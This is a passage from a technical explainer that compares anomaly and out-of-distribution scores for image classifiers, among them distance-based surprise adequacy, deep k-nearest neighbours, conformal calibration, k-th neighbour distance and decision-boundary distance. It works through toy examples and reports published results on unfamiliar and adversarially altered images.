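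They then repeated the calculation with two other measures. The first was the distance from the average length for the species, which gave a credibility of 8% because 6.8 is unusually long even for *versicolor*. The second only checked whether a flower was on the correct side of a dividing band between the species. This flower was, so its credibility was 100%. All three measures led to the correct prediction, *versicolor*, and the statistical guarantee covers all three, but how unusual the flower appeared depended on what each measure took into account.

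### Counts compared with distances

Deep k-nearest neighbours is much like the third iris measure, because it counts neighbours' labels and ignores how far away the neighbours are. Suppose it is applied to the four training inputs from the earlier example, at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in class 1 and at (5, 0) and (6, 0) in class 2, with *k* = 2, a single layer and Euclidean distance. Of the 20 calibration inputs, 18 have no disagreeing neighbours, one has one and one has two. The network assigns all five test inputs to class 1.

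| Test input | DSA | Conformal ratio *R* | Neighbours from class 2 | *p*-value of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0 | 100% |
| B (3, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| C (4.5, 0) | 0.875 | 7 | 2 | 5% |
| D (1, 10) | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 100% |
| E (−7, 0) | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0 | 100% |

C is the most suspicious input by this method, and the labels of both its neighbours suggest that the network should have chosen class 2. D and E are as ordinary as A by this method, although they have the highest DSA of the five. Moving them a thousand times farther from class 2 would make no difference as long as their two nearest neighbours were still in class 1. In this single layer, the count shows whether the network's prediction disagrees with the labels of the nearest training data, but it doesn't measure how far away that data is.

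C also shows why the choice of label matters. Deep k-nearest neighbours would predict class 2 for C, with a credibility of 100%. The warning appears only in the *p*-value of class 1, the network's prediction.

Additional layers could expose D and E. A traffic sign might lie nearest to cats in one layer because of its colours and nearest to horses in another because of its outline, so neither animal would make up most of its neighbours across the layers. Suppose that in a second layer both of D's neighbours belong to class 2, while E has one neighbour from each class. If the calibration inputs have no further disagreements in that layer, the *p*-value of class 1 falls to 5% for D and 10% for E. Calibration makes even one disagreeing neighbour significant when nearly all ordinary inputs have none.

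The method gives an unfamiliar input low credibility only if its neighbours have mixed labels, which the method can't ensure. If the nearest neighbours of an unknown animal's image are all cats in every layer, the image gets full credibility as a cat, however far away those neighbours are. Measuring similarity by angle removes more information about distance, because multiplying a whole trace by ten doesn't change its direction, so its neighbours stay the same.

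Counting is less sensitive than DSA to stray training inputs. A single stray can determine a DSA score, but with 75 neighbours it can change the count by at most one in each layer. But if a class has fewer than 75 training inputs, even its typical members will have some neighbours with other labels. Calibrating all classes together could then make every member of a rare class look suspicious.

### What calibration could add to DSA

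DSA has no natural threshold, and Kim and colleagues set the limit for overly surprising inputs by hand. Conformal prediction accepts any measure of nonconformity, so a tester could also use it to calibrate DSA.

Suppose a tester computes DSA for 1,000 held-out images and 50 score above 1.3. If new images are exchangeable with these, about 5% should also score above 1.3. The tester could flag images above 1.3 as unusual, or set the limit for overly surprising inputs at a higher score that only 1% of held-out images exceed. The tester still has to choose the percentage, but 1% means the same thing for every network, unlike a DSA of 2.

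Deep k-nearest neighbours needs labels for its calibration set, but DSA would not, because it uses the class that the network predicts. The calibration images should still come from outside the training set. Training images may have unusually low scores, even if the tester never compares an image with itself, because the network has adjusted its weights to fit them.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a similar threshold for the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, a score that ignores labels. It flags any new input whose distance exceeds all but a chosen share of the distances within a reference dataset. This score is also called deep k-nearest neighbours, but it is a different method from Papernot and McDaniel's.

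Calibration can't make DSA better at ranking inputs. If one image has a higher DSA than another, it can't have a higher *p*-value, so the order stays the same apart from ties. A tester who labels the 500 most surprising images therefore gains nothing from calibration. Calibrating each class separately could change the order, which might help when some classes are more spread out than others.

A calibrated threshold could also help a tester check a whole pool of images before paying for any labels. If 20% of the images from a new camera exceed a threshold that only 5% of held-out images exceed, the new images probably differ from the old ones.

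### Credibility on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 75 neighbours per layer and held out 750 test images for calibration, or 850 for GTSRB. Replacing the network's predictions with those of deep k-nearest neighbours hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

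They then gave the MNIST and SVHN networks images that the training data did not cover. Two sets came from other sources, NotMNIST (the letters A to J in computer fonts) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They made two more by rotating the ordinary test images by 45 degrees. The averages were as follows.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
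|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in all four cases, as it should be for images with little support in the training data. It was below 10% only for the MNIST network, although Papernot and McDaniel state in their introduction that it was below 10% on such inputs, without limiting the claim to that network.

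These averages don't show that credibility separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones better, because the two scores have different scales. Softmax confidence can't fall below 10% with ten classes, while credibility can fall to 0. Ordinary images also tend to score lower on credibility. Softmax confidence was above 80% for nearly all ordinary test images, so it too fell sharply on the unfamiliar ones. A fair comparison would need a measure such as AUC-ROC.

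Credibility is also not the probability that a prediction is correct. Papernot and McDaniel checked whether accuracy rose in step with each score on the ordinary test images, and it did so more closely for softmax confidence than for credibility. They argue that credibility is still more informative because it uses the whole range from 0 to 1. However, calibration itself spreads the scores out. If there are no ties, about one ordinary image in ten gets a *p*-value below 10% for its true label, even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

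The method also helped find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where it gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In MNIST they found a 4 labelled as a 9, and in SVHN a 5 labelled as a 1, along with several ambiguous images. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs. Such a check could keep testers from counting a correct prediction as a fault.

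The neighbours can help explain a prediction. A network trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and the ten nearest training images of that class in the last hidden layer all showed basketball players. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players. The researchers suggest that the ball had contributed to the first prediction. A tester could look at the reference point of a high-DSA input in the same way, though one image is weaker evidence than ten.

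### Adversarial images

Papernot and McDaniel also altered their test images with three attacks on the underlying network: the fast gradient sign method (which changes all the pixels in one step), the basic iterative method (which takes many smaller steps), and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the network and deep k-nearest neighbours each classified correctly.

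| Attack | MNIST, network | MNIST, neighbours | SVHN, network | SVHN, neighbours | GTSRB, network | GTSRB, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| Basic iterative | 0.7 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 | 4.7 | 80.5 | 3.0 | 74.5 |

The neighbours' labels gave the correct class for most images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, but for relatively few altered by the basic iterative method. Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recoveries to the first layers, where the altered images still had neighbours from their original class. This may also help explain why Kim and colleagues' LSA performed worse than guessing on Carlini and Wagner images when computed from the last hidden layer, where the images may already lie among training images of the wrong class.

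Most of the altered traffic signs had a credibility below 50%, whereas softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 90% for the first two attacks. Credibility was generally high only when the method had recovered the correct label. As with the unfamiliar images, Papernot and McDaniel plot accuracy at each level of credibility but do not give a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

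These attacks were designed to fool the network and took no account of the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel also tried one that makes an image's first-layer output resemble that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images, although they argue that many of the altered images would confuse people too. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found the method vulnerable to small perturbations designed against it. Rejecting low-credibility predictions caught many, but not all, of the perturbed images and noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary ones.

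This matters most when someone is trying to deceive the system. For a tester sorting ordinary camera images, the lack of sensitivity to distance is probably the greater weakness.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use the method, often in a modified form. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems*, applied it to a network that helps a radio mast choose one of 128 narrow beams to reach a phone. An unusual pattern of signal strengths, perhaps caused by jamming, could lead the network to choose the wrong beam. The researchers used ten neighbours per layer and calibrated the counts on held-out data from a simulated district of Boston.

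They report that the method made outlier detection up to 8.5 times more robust than softmax confidence. Their outliers were signals altered with the fast gradient sign method, which doesn't target the neighbours, so the result doesn't address Sitawarin and Wagner's objection. Counting labels may also be too crude for this task, because a neighbour labelled with the adjacent beam counts as a full disagreement, just like one labelled with a beam pointing in another direction.

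*DANCE* (2026) proposes another conformal method based on neighbours. One of its baselines is a version of deep k-nearest neighbours that uses 75 neighbours in a single layer. This version still counts labels and calibrates the result, but it omits the comparison between layers, which is the step most likely to detect inputs such as D and E.

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the layers separate instead of adding up their counts. It calculates the share of disagreeing neighbours in each layer and the depth after which the neighbours' majority label consistently matches the network's final prediction. An image whose neighbours agree with that prediction from the second layer onwards is probably easier than one whose neighbours agree only at the end. Adding up the counts hides this difference, because 40 disagreeing neighbours count the same in the first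 layer as in the last.

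## Scores that use only novelty or only closeness to the boundary

DSA is high for an input far from all the training data, like D in the earlier example, but it also rises as an input like C approaches another class. Other scores measure only novelty or only closeness to the boundary. The distance to the *k*-th nearest training input measures novelty and ignores classes. The distance to the decision boundary can be calculated from the network's weights without any training data.

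### Distance to the *k*-th nearest training input

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a novelty score with four steps:

1. Run the network on every training input, record its trace in the last hidden layer, and divide the trace by its own length.
2. Do the same for the test input.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from the test input's trace to the *k*-th nearest training trace, whatever its class.
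4. Flag the test input as out-of-distribution if this distance exceeds a threshold, set so that about 95% of ordinary inputs fall below it.

If *z*(*x*) = α(*x*)/‖α(*x*)‖ is the rescaled trace and *t*_k is the *k*-th nearest training input, the score is

*r*_k(*x*) = ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*t*_k)‖.

The method uses neither labels nor predictions, unlike Papernot and McDaniel's similarly named method. Setting the threshold requires only ordinary data. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of *k* between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

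A large *k* makes the score less sensitive to stray training inputs. One stray at (1, 9.9) cut the DSA of D from 2.5 to 0.009, but with *k* = 50 an input needs 50 training inputs nearby to look familiar. However, valid but rare inputs can then look novel. If only 20 training images show a 7 with a bar through the stem, a new image of this kind may be far from its 50th neighbour.

Rescaling the traces turned out to be essential. On an ImageNet network, it cut the share of out-of-distribution images that went undetected by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary images tend to produce longer traces than unfamiliar ones, and long traces can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For example, the traces (10, 0) and (8, 6) are 6.3 apart, while (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are only 0.63 apart, although the angle between them is the same. After rescaling, only the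 angle θ matters, because two vectors of length 1 satisfy

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A possible weakness of DSA is that it uses traces at their original length, so an unfamiliar input could have a small dist_a only because its trace is short. Dividing by dist_b may partly correct for this, since a reference point with a short trace is probably also closer to the other classes.

Rescaling can also remove useful information. In the example, A, B and C all point in the same direction as the training input at (1, 0), so after rescaling all four have the same trace and the distances between them become zero. This is an extreme case because every training input in the example lies on one line, whereas real classes usually differ in direction as well.

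If the *k*-th neighbour is far away, the training data near the test input must be sparse, so *r*_k can be used to estimate their density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on *r*_k reproduces the best possible decision based on this estimate, provided that out-of-distribution inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the density estimate is accurate.

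The score doesn't use classes, so it also works for networks that predict numbers, where DSA is undefined. *MOOD* (2026) is a benchmark of 17 detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials. It includes a version of the score that averages the distances to the 20 or 50 nearest neighbours.

### Results in 2022 and since

Sun and colleagues measured the percentage of out-of-distribution images that went undetected when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The table gives this percentage averaged over several out-of-distribution datasets. The Mahalanobis scores, like MDSA, measure distance to class averages. Contrastive training teaches the network to place images of the same class close together.

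| Training data and method | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | *k*-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 57.7 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | Not given | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 67.0 | 87.4 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | Not given | 63.2 | 38.5 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between types of image. With standard training on ImageNet, neighbour distance missed 10.9% of texture images but 78.2% of photographs of places. Softmax confidence missed 74.0% of the photographs of places. Close-ups of textures look unlike most ImageNet photographs, while photographs of places probably share many features with them.

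The method also worked almost as well with far fewer training images. On the contrastive ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced *k* proportionally, from 1,000 to 10. The share of missed images rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. DSA has no *k* to reduce because it always uses the single nearest neighbour.

Neighbour distance has remained a strong baseline. According to *COMBOOD* (2026), it did best among the detectors that need no retraining in OpenOOD, a public benchmark that tests many detectors under the same conditions. *COMBOOD* reports that its own method gives a statistically significant improvement over neighbour distance on most of the datasets.

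Neighbour distance is worse at detecting unfamiliar images when they resemble the training classes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists an AUC-ROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.930 for clearly different images and 0.906 for similar ones. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.824 and 0.802. The gap was much wider on ImageNet, where *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives 0.902 for clearly different images and 0.711 for similar ones, using a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Softmax confidence reached 0.852 on the clearly different images.

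The performance of neighbour distance also depends on the network. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) compares it with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a score from the output. With a ResNet-50, the average AUC-ROC on ImageNet was 0.825 for neighbour distance and 0.867 for ReAct. With the smaller MobileNet-V2, the averages were 0.711 and 0.814. On textures, however, neighbour distance did better than ReAct with both networks.

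In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected a harder test set of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One example is a fish called a Denison barb that annotators had labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors, including neighbour distance and a boundary-based detector described below, on networks trained with ImageNet labels. With a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images through, every combination of network and detector missed more than half of the 655 images. Mahalanobis scores did best on six of the eight networks, each time in a version that rescales the traces first. Part of neighbour distance's advantage over Mahalanobis distance in 2022 may therefore have come from rescaling rather than from using neighbours.

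High AUC-ROC values for fitted detectors should also be read with caution. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to out-of-distribution images and tested them first on new images from the same source, then on images from a source left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector fitted to whole traces had an AUC-ROC of 0.945 on the familiar source but 0.747 on the new one. A score that was not fitted to any out-of-distribution images reached 0.808. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's separate validation images did not inflate the results, so choosing *k* this way is probably safe, although Lee and Kang tested a different constant.

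Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some errors and flag some correct predictions, because a network may misclassify an ordinary photograph of a cat or correctly classify an unusually bright one. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues therefore designed a monitor to find unreliable predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. For each class, it keeps the traces of typical training inputs that the network classified correctly. It flags a test input if its trace is too far, on average, from those kept for the predicted class. The threshold also takes into account the training inputs of that class that the network misclassified. The distance resembles dist_a, but it uses many training inputs and excludes misclassified ones.

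The monitor was tested on 16 combinations of ordinary images and images from new classes, and an alarm counted as correct only if the network's prediction was wrong. It tied for the best average rank with another method based on activations, ahead of softmax confidence and two other scores based on the output. But the network can't be right about an image from a new class, so nearly every novel input in these tests was also an error.

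### An older rule with the same two steps

Around 2000, Tax and Duin worked on one-class classification, which decides whether an object belongs to a single known class without using examples of anything else. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a survey of the field, describes the rule in Tax's 2001 thesis:

1. Find the training object nearest to the test object.
2. Find that training object's own nearest neighbour in the training set.
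3. Accept the test object if the first distance is no greater than the second.

If *n*(*x*) is the nearest training object to *x*, other than *x* itself, the rule accepts *x* when

‖*x* − *n*(*x*)‖ / ‖*n*(*x*) − *n*(*n*(*x*))‖ ≤ 1.

The test object must lie in a region at least as crowded as the one around its nearest neighbour. The survey notes that the *k*-th neighbour, or an average over *k* neighbours, can replace the nearest one. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) describes a variant that lets the user choose a threshold other than 1.

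DSA has the same two-step form as Tax and Duin's rule, but it takes the second neighbour from another class rather than the same class.

For class 1 of the example, whose two training inputs are 1 apart, the older ratio is 0.5 for A, 2 for B, 3.5 for C, 10 for D and 7 for E. DSA ranks the five inputs in the same order. The older rule would accept only A.

The two denominators can give different results when some classes are more tightly packed than others. Suppose neighbouring traces are 0.1 apart among the training 1s and 1 apart among the training 8s, and both classes are 5 from the nearest other class. A test input 0.5 from its reference point has a DSA of 0.1 in either class. The older ratio is 5 for the 1 and 0.5 for the 8, because a distance of 0.5 is unusual among the 1s but normal among the 8s.

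The older rule therefore partly addresses Kim and colleagues' objection that dist_a alone doesn't show whether an input lies in a crowded region. It could also provide a ratio for networks without classes, such as steering networks. But if the training set contains two almost identical images of a cat, the second distance is nearly zero and any other image close to them gets a very high ratio. DSA has this problem only when the near-duplicates belong to different classes.

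Both ratios fail in the same way near a stray training input. Suppose class 1 has a stray at (1, 9.9). D is then 0.1 from the stray, and the stray is 9.9 from its own nearest neighbour, so the older ratio for D falls from 10 to about 0.01.

### The exact distance to the decision boundary

In most classifiers, the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores is linear. If *z* is the trace in that layer, class *c* has the score

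*s*_c = *w*_c·*z* + *b*_c,

where the weight vector *w*_c and the number *b*_c come from training. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how far the trace must move before the prediction changes.

Let *a* be the predicted class. Its lead over another class *c* is

*s*_a − *s*_c = (*w*_a − *w*_c)·*z* + (*b*_a − *b*_c).

Moving the trace by a vector δ changes this lead by (*w*_a − *w*_c)·δ. For a move of a given length, the lead shrinks fastest if δ points directly against *w*_a − *w*_c, and it then falls by ‖*w*_a − *w*_c‖ per unit of distance. Class *c* can therefore catch up only after a move of at least

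*D*_c = (*s*_a − *s*_c) / ‖*w*_a − *w*_c‖.

The prediction changes once any class overtakes *a*, so the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these values:

*D* = min *D*_c, over all classes *c* ≠ *a*.

No class can catch up within a shorter distance, and the class with the smallest value catches up at exactly this one.

For example, suppose the score of class 1 is always 4.8 and the score of class 2 equals the first neuron's activation. The network then predicts class 2 whenever that activation exceeds 4.8, as in the earlier example. The first neuron's activation for C is 4.5, so the score of class 1 is 0.3 higher than that of class 2. The weight vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are 1 apart, so C is 0.3 from the boundary.

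Doubling all the scores would double both the lead and the difference between the weight vectors, so the distance would stay at 0.3, but the softmax confidence would rise from 0.57 to 0.65. With only two classes, however, distance and confidence always rank inputs in the same order, because both depend only on the lead. Boundary distance can produce a different ranking only with three or more classes, where ‖*w*_a − *w*_c‖ may differ between pairs of classes.

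The formula is exact for the nearest boundary, but *D*_c can be too small for a particular class farther away. Suppose a trace has one activation *v*, and three classes have the scores 0, *v* − 1 and 2*v* − 4. At *v* = 0 the first class wins. The formula gives a distance of 2 to the third class, because the third class ties with the first at *v* = 2. But the second class has the highest score there, and the third wins only beyond *v* = 3.

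These distances also apply only to the last hidden layer. A tiny change to the pixels can move the trace a long way, so an input far from the boundary in that layer may still be easy to attack.

### A detector based on boundary distance

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, used this formula and found that out-of-distribution images tend to be closer to the decision boundaries than ordinary ones. For example, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers were closer on average than ordinary test images. This supports part of Kim and colleagues' boundary argument, since novelty and closeness to a boundary often occur together. However, inputs like E can still be far from both the data and the boundary.

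Liu and Qin also found that the boundary distance grows as a trace moves away from the average training trace, for ordinary and unfamiliar images alike. A remote unfamiliar image can therefore be as far from the boundaries as a more typical ordinary one. To correct for this, their detector divides by the distance to the average trace μ:

score = average of *D*_c over all other classes / ‖*z* − μ‖.

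A low score suggests an out-of-distribution input. On an ImageNet network, the average boundary distance alone had a mean AUC-ROC of 0.865 over four collections of unfamiliar images. The distance to the average trace alone had a mean of 0.518, close to guessing, but dividing the average boundary distance by it raised the mean to 0.893.

Because of the division, the detector no longer measures only closeness to the boundary. In the example, the average training trace is (3, 0). D is 3.8 from the decision boundary and E is 11.8, so before the division both look safer than A, which is 3.3 away. After the division, A scores 2.2, E 1.18, D 0.37 and C 0.2. D and E now look more suspicious than A because they are far from the average. B lies exactly on the average, so it has no score, but this should almost never happen in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

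Liu and Qin also tested how many boundaries to include. Performance was worst with only the nearest one and improved as they added more. The distance to the nearest boundary shows how easily the prediction could change, but an image that belongs to none of the classes may be unusually close to many boundaries at once.

The detector is fast because the network has already computed the class scores, and the detector stores one average trace instead of every training trace. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin measured 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the boundary calculation, compared with 1.95 for neighbour distance. The table below compares the average AUC-ROC of three scores.

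| Network and training data | Softmax confidence | *k*-th neighbour | Boundary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.966 | 0.962 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Not given | 0.918 | 0.929 |

The boundary detector clearly outperformed neighbour distance only with the ResNet-50. Even with that model, neighbour distance did better on textures, scoring 0.971 against 0.921.

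Later comparisons suggest that the boundary detector's success depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on several small image datasets. With convolutional networks, the boundary detector was often among the best for images that differed moderately or greatly from the training data, but methods based on the raw class scores did best for similar images. With vision transformers, other methods did best, mainly those that measure how much of a trace falls outside the main directions of the training traces.

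The best choice of score also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no detector was best for all of them. A tester would therefore do well to compare a few scores on the network being tested before relying on one.

### Five inputs under four scores

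The table below lists DSA, the trust score, the label count from deep k-nearest neighbours with *k* = 2, and the distance to the nearest training input of any class. Distances are in the original space, without rescaling. A low value is suspicious for the trust score, and a high value is suspicious for the other three.

| Test input | DSA | Trust score | Other-class neighbours among two | Distance to nearest training input |
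|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 0) | 0.125 | 7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (3, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C (4.5, 0) | 0.875 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D (1, 10) | 2.5 | 1.08 | 0 | 10 |
| E (−7, 0) | 1.4 | 1.71 | 0 | 7 |

All four scores treat A as ordinary. It is close to class 1, which the network predicts, and far from class 2.

B is halfway between the classes, so its trust score is 1 and it has one neighbour from each class. DSA gives it 0.5, the lowest possible value on the nearest-neighbour boundary, so B looks less suspicious than C, D and E. The plain distance of 2 shows only that B is in a gap, since it would be the same if the training inputs on both sides belonged to class 1.

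The scores differ most on C. The trust score and the label count both rank it most suspicious, because the nearest training data belong to class 2. The plain distance gives C and A the same score, since each is 0.5 from a training input. DSA ranks C in the middle because it doesn't use C's distance from class 2.

D has the highest DSA and the greatest plain distance, but no neighbours from class 2. Its trust score of 1.08 is almost the same as B's, although B is five times closer to the training data.

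E is also remote, but it lies on the far side of class 1. That makes class 1 clearly the closer class, so only A has a higher trust score. DSA and plain distance both rank E just below D.

For every input except C, no training input of any class is closer than the reference point, so the plain distance equals dist_a. DSA and plain distance therefore disagree mainly about C, whose nearest training input belongs to the class the network did not predict.

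## How well the score detects adversarial and corrupted inputs

Researchers often check a surprise score by mixing ordinary test images with altered copies and seeing whether the copies score higher. Weiss and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on whether the network classifies the images correctly. An altered 3 should score higher than an unaltered 3, even if the network classifies the altered one correctly and mistakes the unaltered one for an 8.

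### Five attacks on two small networks

Kim and colleagues ran this test in their original study on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which had test accuracies of 99.31% and 82.27%. They altered all 10,000 test images in each dataset with five attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM-A and BIM-B), and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the pixels that most affect the prediction. BIM-A normally stops when the network makes an error, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps.

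For each attack, they randomly picked 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images and fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that an image had been altered from its DSA. They then tested this detector on the remaining 9,000 images of each kind. The AUC-ROC values below are for traces that included all neurons.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
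| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

Detection was nearly perfect on MNIST but much less reliable on CIFAR-10. For the BIM-B attack, an altered CIFAR-10 image had a higher DSA than an original one in only about 70% of pairs.

Each detector was trained on the same attack it later had to detect, but this advantage should have had little effect on these figures. A logistic regression with a single input gives a probability that either rises or falls steadily with that input, so it can reverse the ranking but can't otherwise change it. As long as the regression learned that a higher DSA is more suspicious, the AUC-ROC is the same as for DSA without any training. The advantage matters more for choosing a threshold, since one that suits FGSM may miss most C&W images.

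In the journal version, when Kim and colleagues dropped eight of the 128 neurons in an MNIST layer, the AUC-ROC of LSA, the density-based score, fell from 0.69 to 0.34 for C&W, which is worse than chance. DSA stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 in the same comparison. The regression may have learned the wrong direction for LSA, since reversing the ranking of a score with an AUC-ROC of 0.66 gives 0.34.

### Why a tiny perturbation can raise DSA

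An adversarial perturbation too faint for people to notice may hardly change the activation trace, at least in the first layers. DSA can still rise sharply, because the attack changes the predicted class and DSA compares the trace with those of training inputs in that class.

Input A in the earlier example is at (1.5, 0), and its DSA is 0.125 when the network assigns it to class 1. Suppose an attack barely moves the trace but changes the prediction to class 2. The reference point is now (5, 0), so dist_a is 3.5. The class 1 training input nearest to that point is (1, 0), so dist_b is 4. The DSA is now 0.875, seven times the original value.

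Misclassifying an original image can raise its DSA in the same way, causing a false alarm. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 1,770 of the 10,000 original images, compared with 69 for the MNIST network. If DSA ranked these 1,770 no better than chance against the altered images but separated all the other originals perfectly, the AUC-ROC would be 0.91. Misclassified originals could explain part of the gap between the two datasets, but probably not all of it, since three of the five CIFAR-10 values are below 0.8.

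An attack that rarely changes the prediction should be harder to detect. The journal version allows a rough check of this, because Kim and colleagues also report their CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on the altered images. Its accuracy on the originals was 50.5%.

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on altered images | AUC-ROC of DSA |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0% | 0.856 |
| FGSM | 13.1% | 0.639 |
| BIM-B | 17.6% | 0.601 |
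| BIM-A | 44.4% | 0.527 |

The more an attack lowered the model's accuracy, the better DSA detected it. DSA did little better than guessing on BIM-A, which barely lowered accuracy. Four attacks are too few to prove that the drop in accuracy explains how well DSA detects an attack, especially as the attacks also differ in how they change the pixels. But the results suggest that a low AUC-ROC may sometimes be due more to a weak attack than to a problem with DSA.

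### The choice of layer

Kim and colleagues also computed DSA from one layer at a time. The choice of layer made little difference on MNIST, where the AUC-ROC was at least 0.97 for every layer and attack, but it mattered much more on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of the network's eleven layers, with the average over the five attacks in the last column.

| Source of the trace | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Average |
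|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.806 |
| Activation layer 1 | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.739 | 0.791 | 0.684 |
| Activation layer 3 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.735 | 0.799 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| Activation layer 5 | 0.815 | 0.703 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| Activation layer 6 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.767 |
| Activation layer 7 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
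| Activation layer 8 (deepest) | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.833 |

The deepest layer gave the highest AUC-ROC for BIM-B, JSMA and C&W. For BIM-B, it reached 0.905, compared with 0.717 using all neurons. But for FGSM, the third activation layer was best at 0.833, while the deepest layer reached 0.704.

One possible reason is that FGSM spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so the pattern could change many of their activations. Later layers respond more to shapes and objects. They may discard the pattern and keep only its effect on the prediction, so the activation trace would be much like that of an ordinary member of the wrong class.

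The C&W attack changes the input as little as it can, so activations in the early layers change little. The effect has to grow from layer to layer until the prediction changes. For the same reason, the final trace may also lie just across the decision boundary, some distance from typical training inputs of the predicted class.

Kim and colleagues did not test these explanations, and depth alone can't explain the results. The AUC-ROC for BIM-B rose to 0.833 in the fifth activation layer, dropped to 0.712 in the sixth and then rose to 0.905 in the eighth.

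They concluded from the first study that using a single layer gave much more accurate results than using all neurons together, and that DSA benefited from a deeper layer. The first conclusion depends on choosing the right layer. For FGSM, using all neurons was more accurate than using the deepest layer, and for BIM-A it was more accurate than using any single layer.

The second conclusion did not hold in the journal version, where Kim and colleagues tested DSA, LSA and MDSA (the score based on distance to class averages) on four datasets, this time fitting each detector to only 1% of the images. The deepest layer gave the best detector in just 17 of 57 combinations of score, dataset and attack. Weiss and Tonella explain that the usual reason for choosing a late layer is that later layers process higher-level features, and this result is evidence against that reason.

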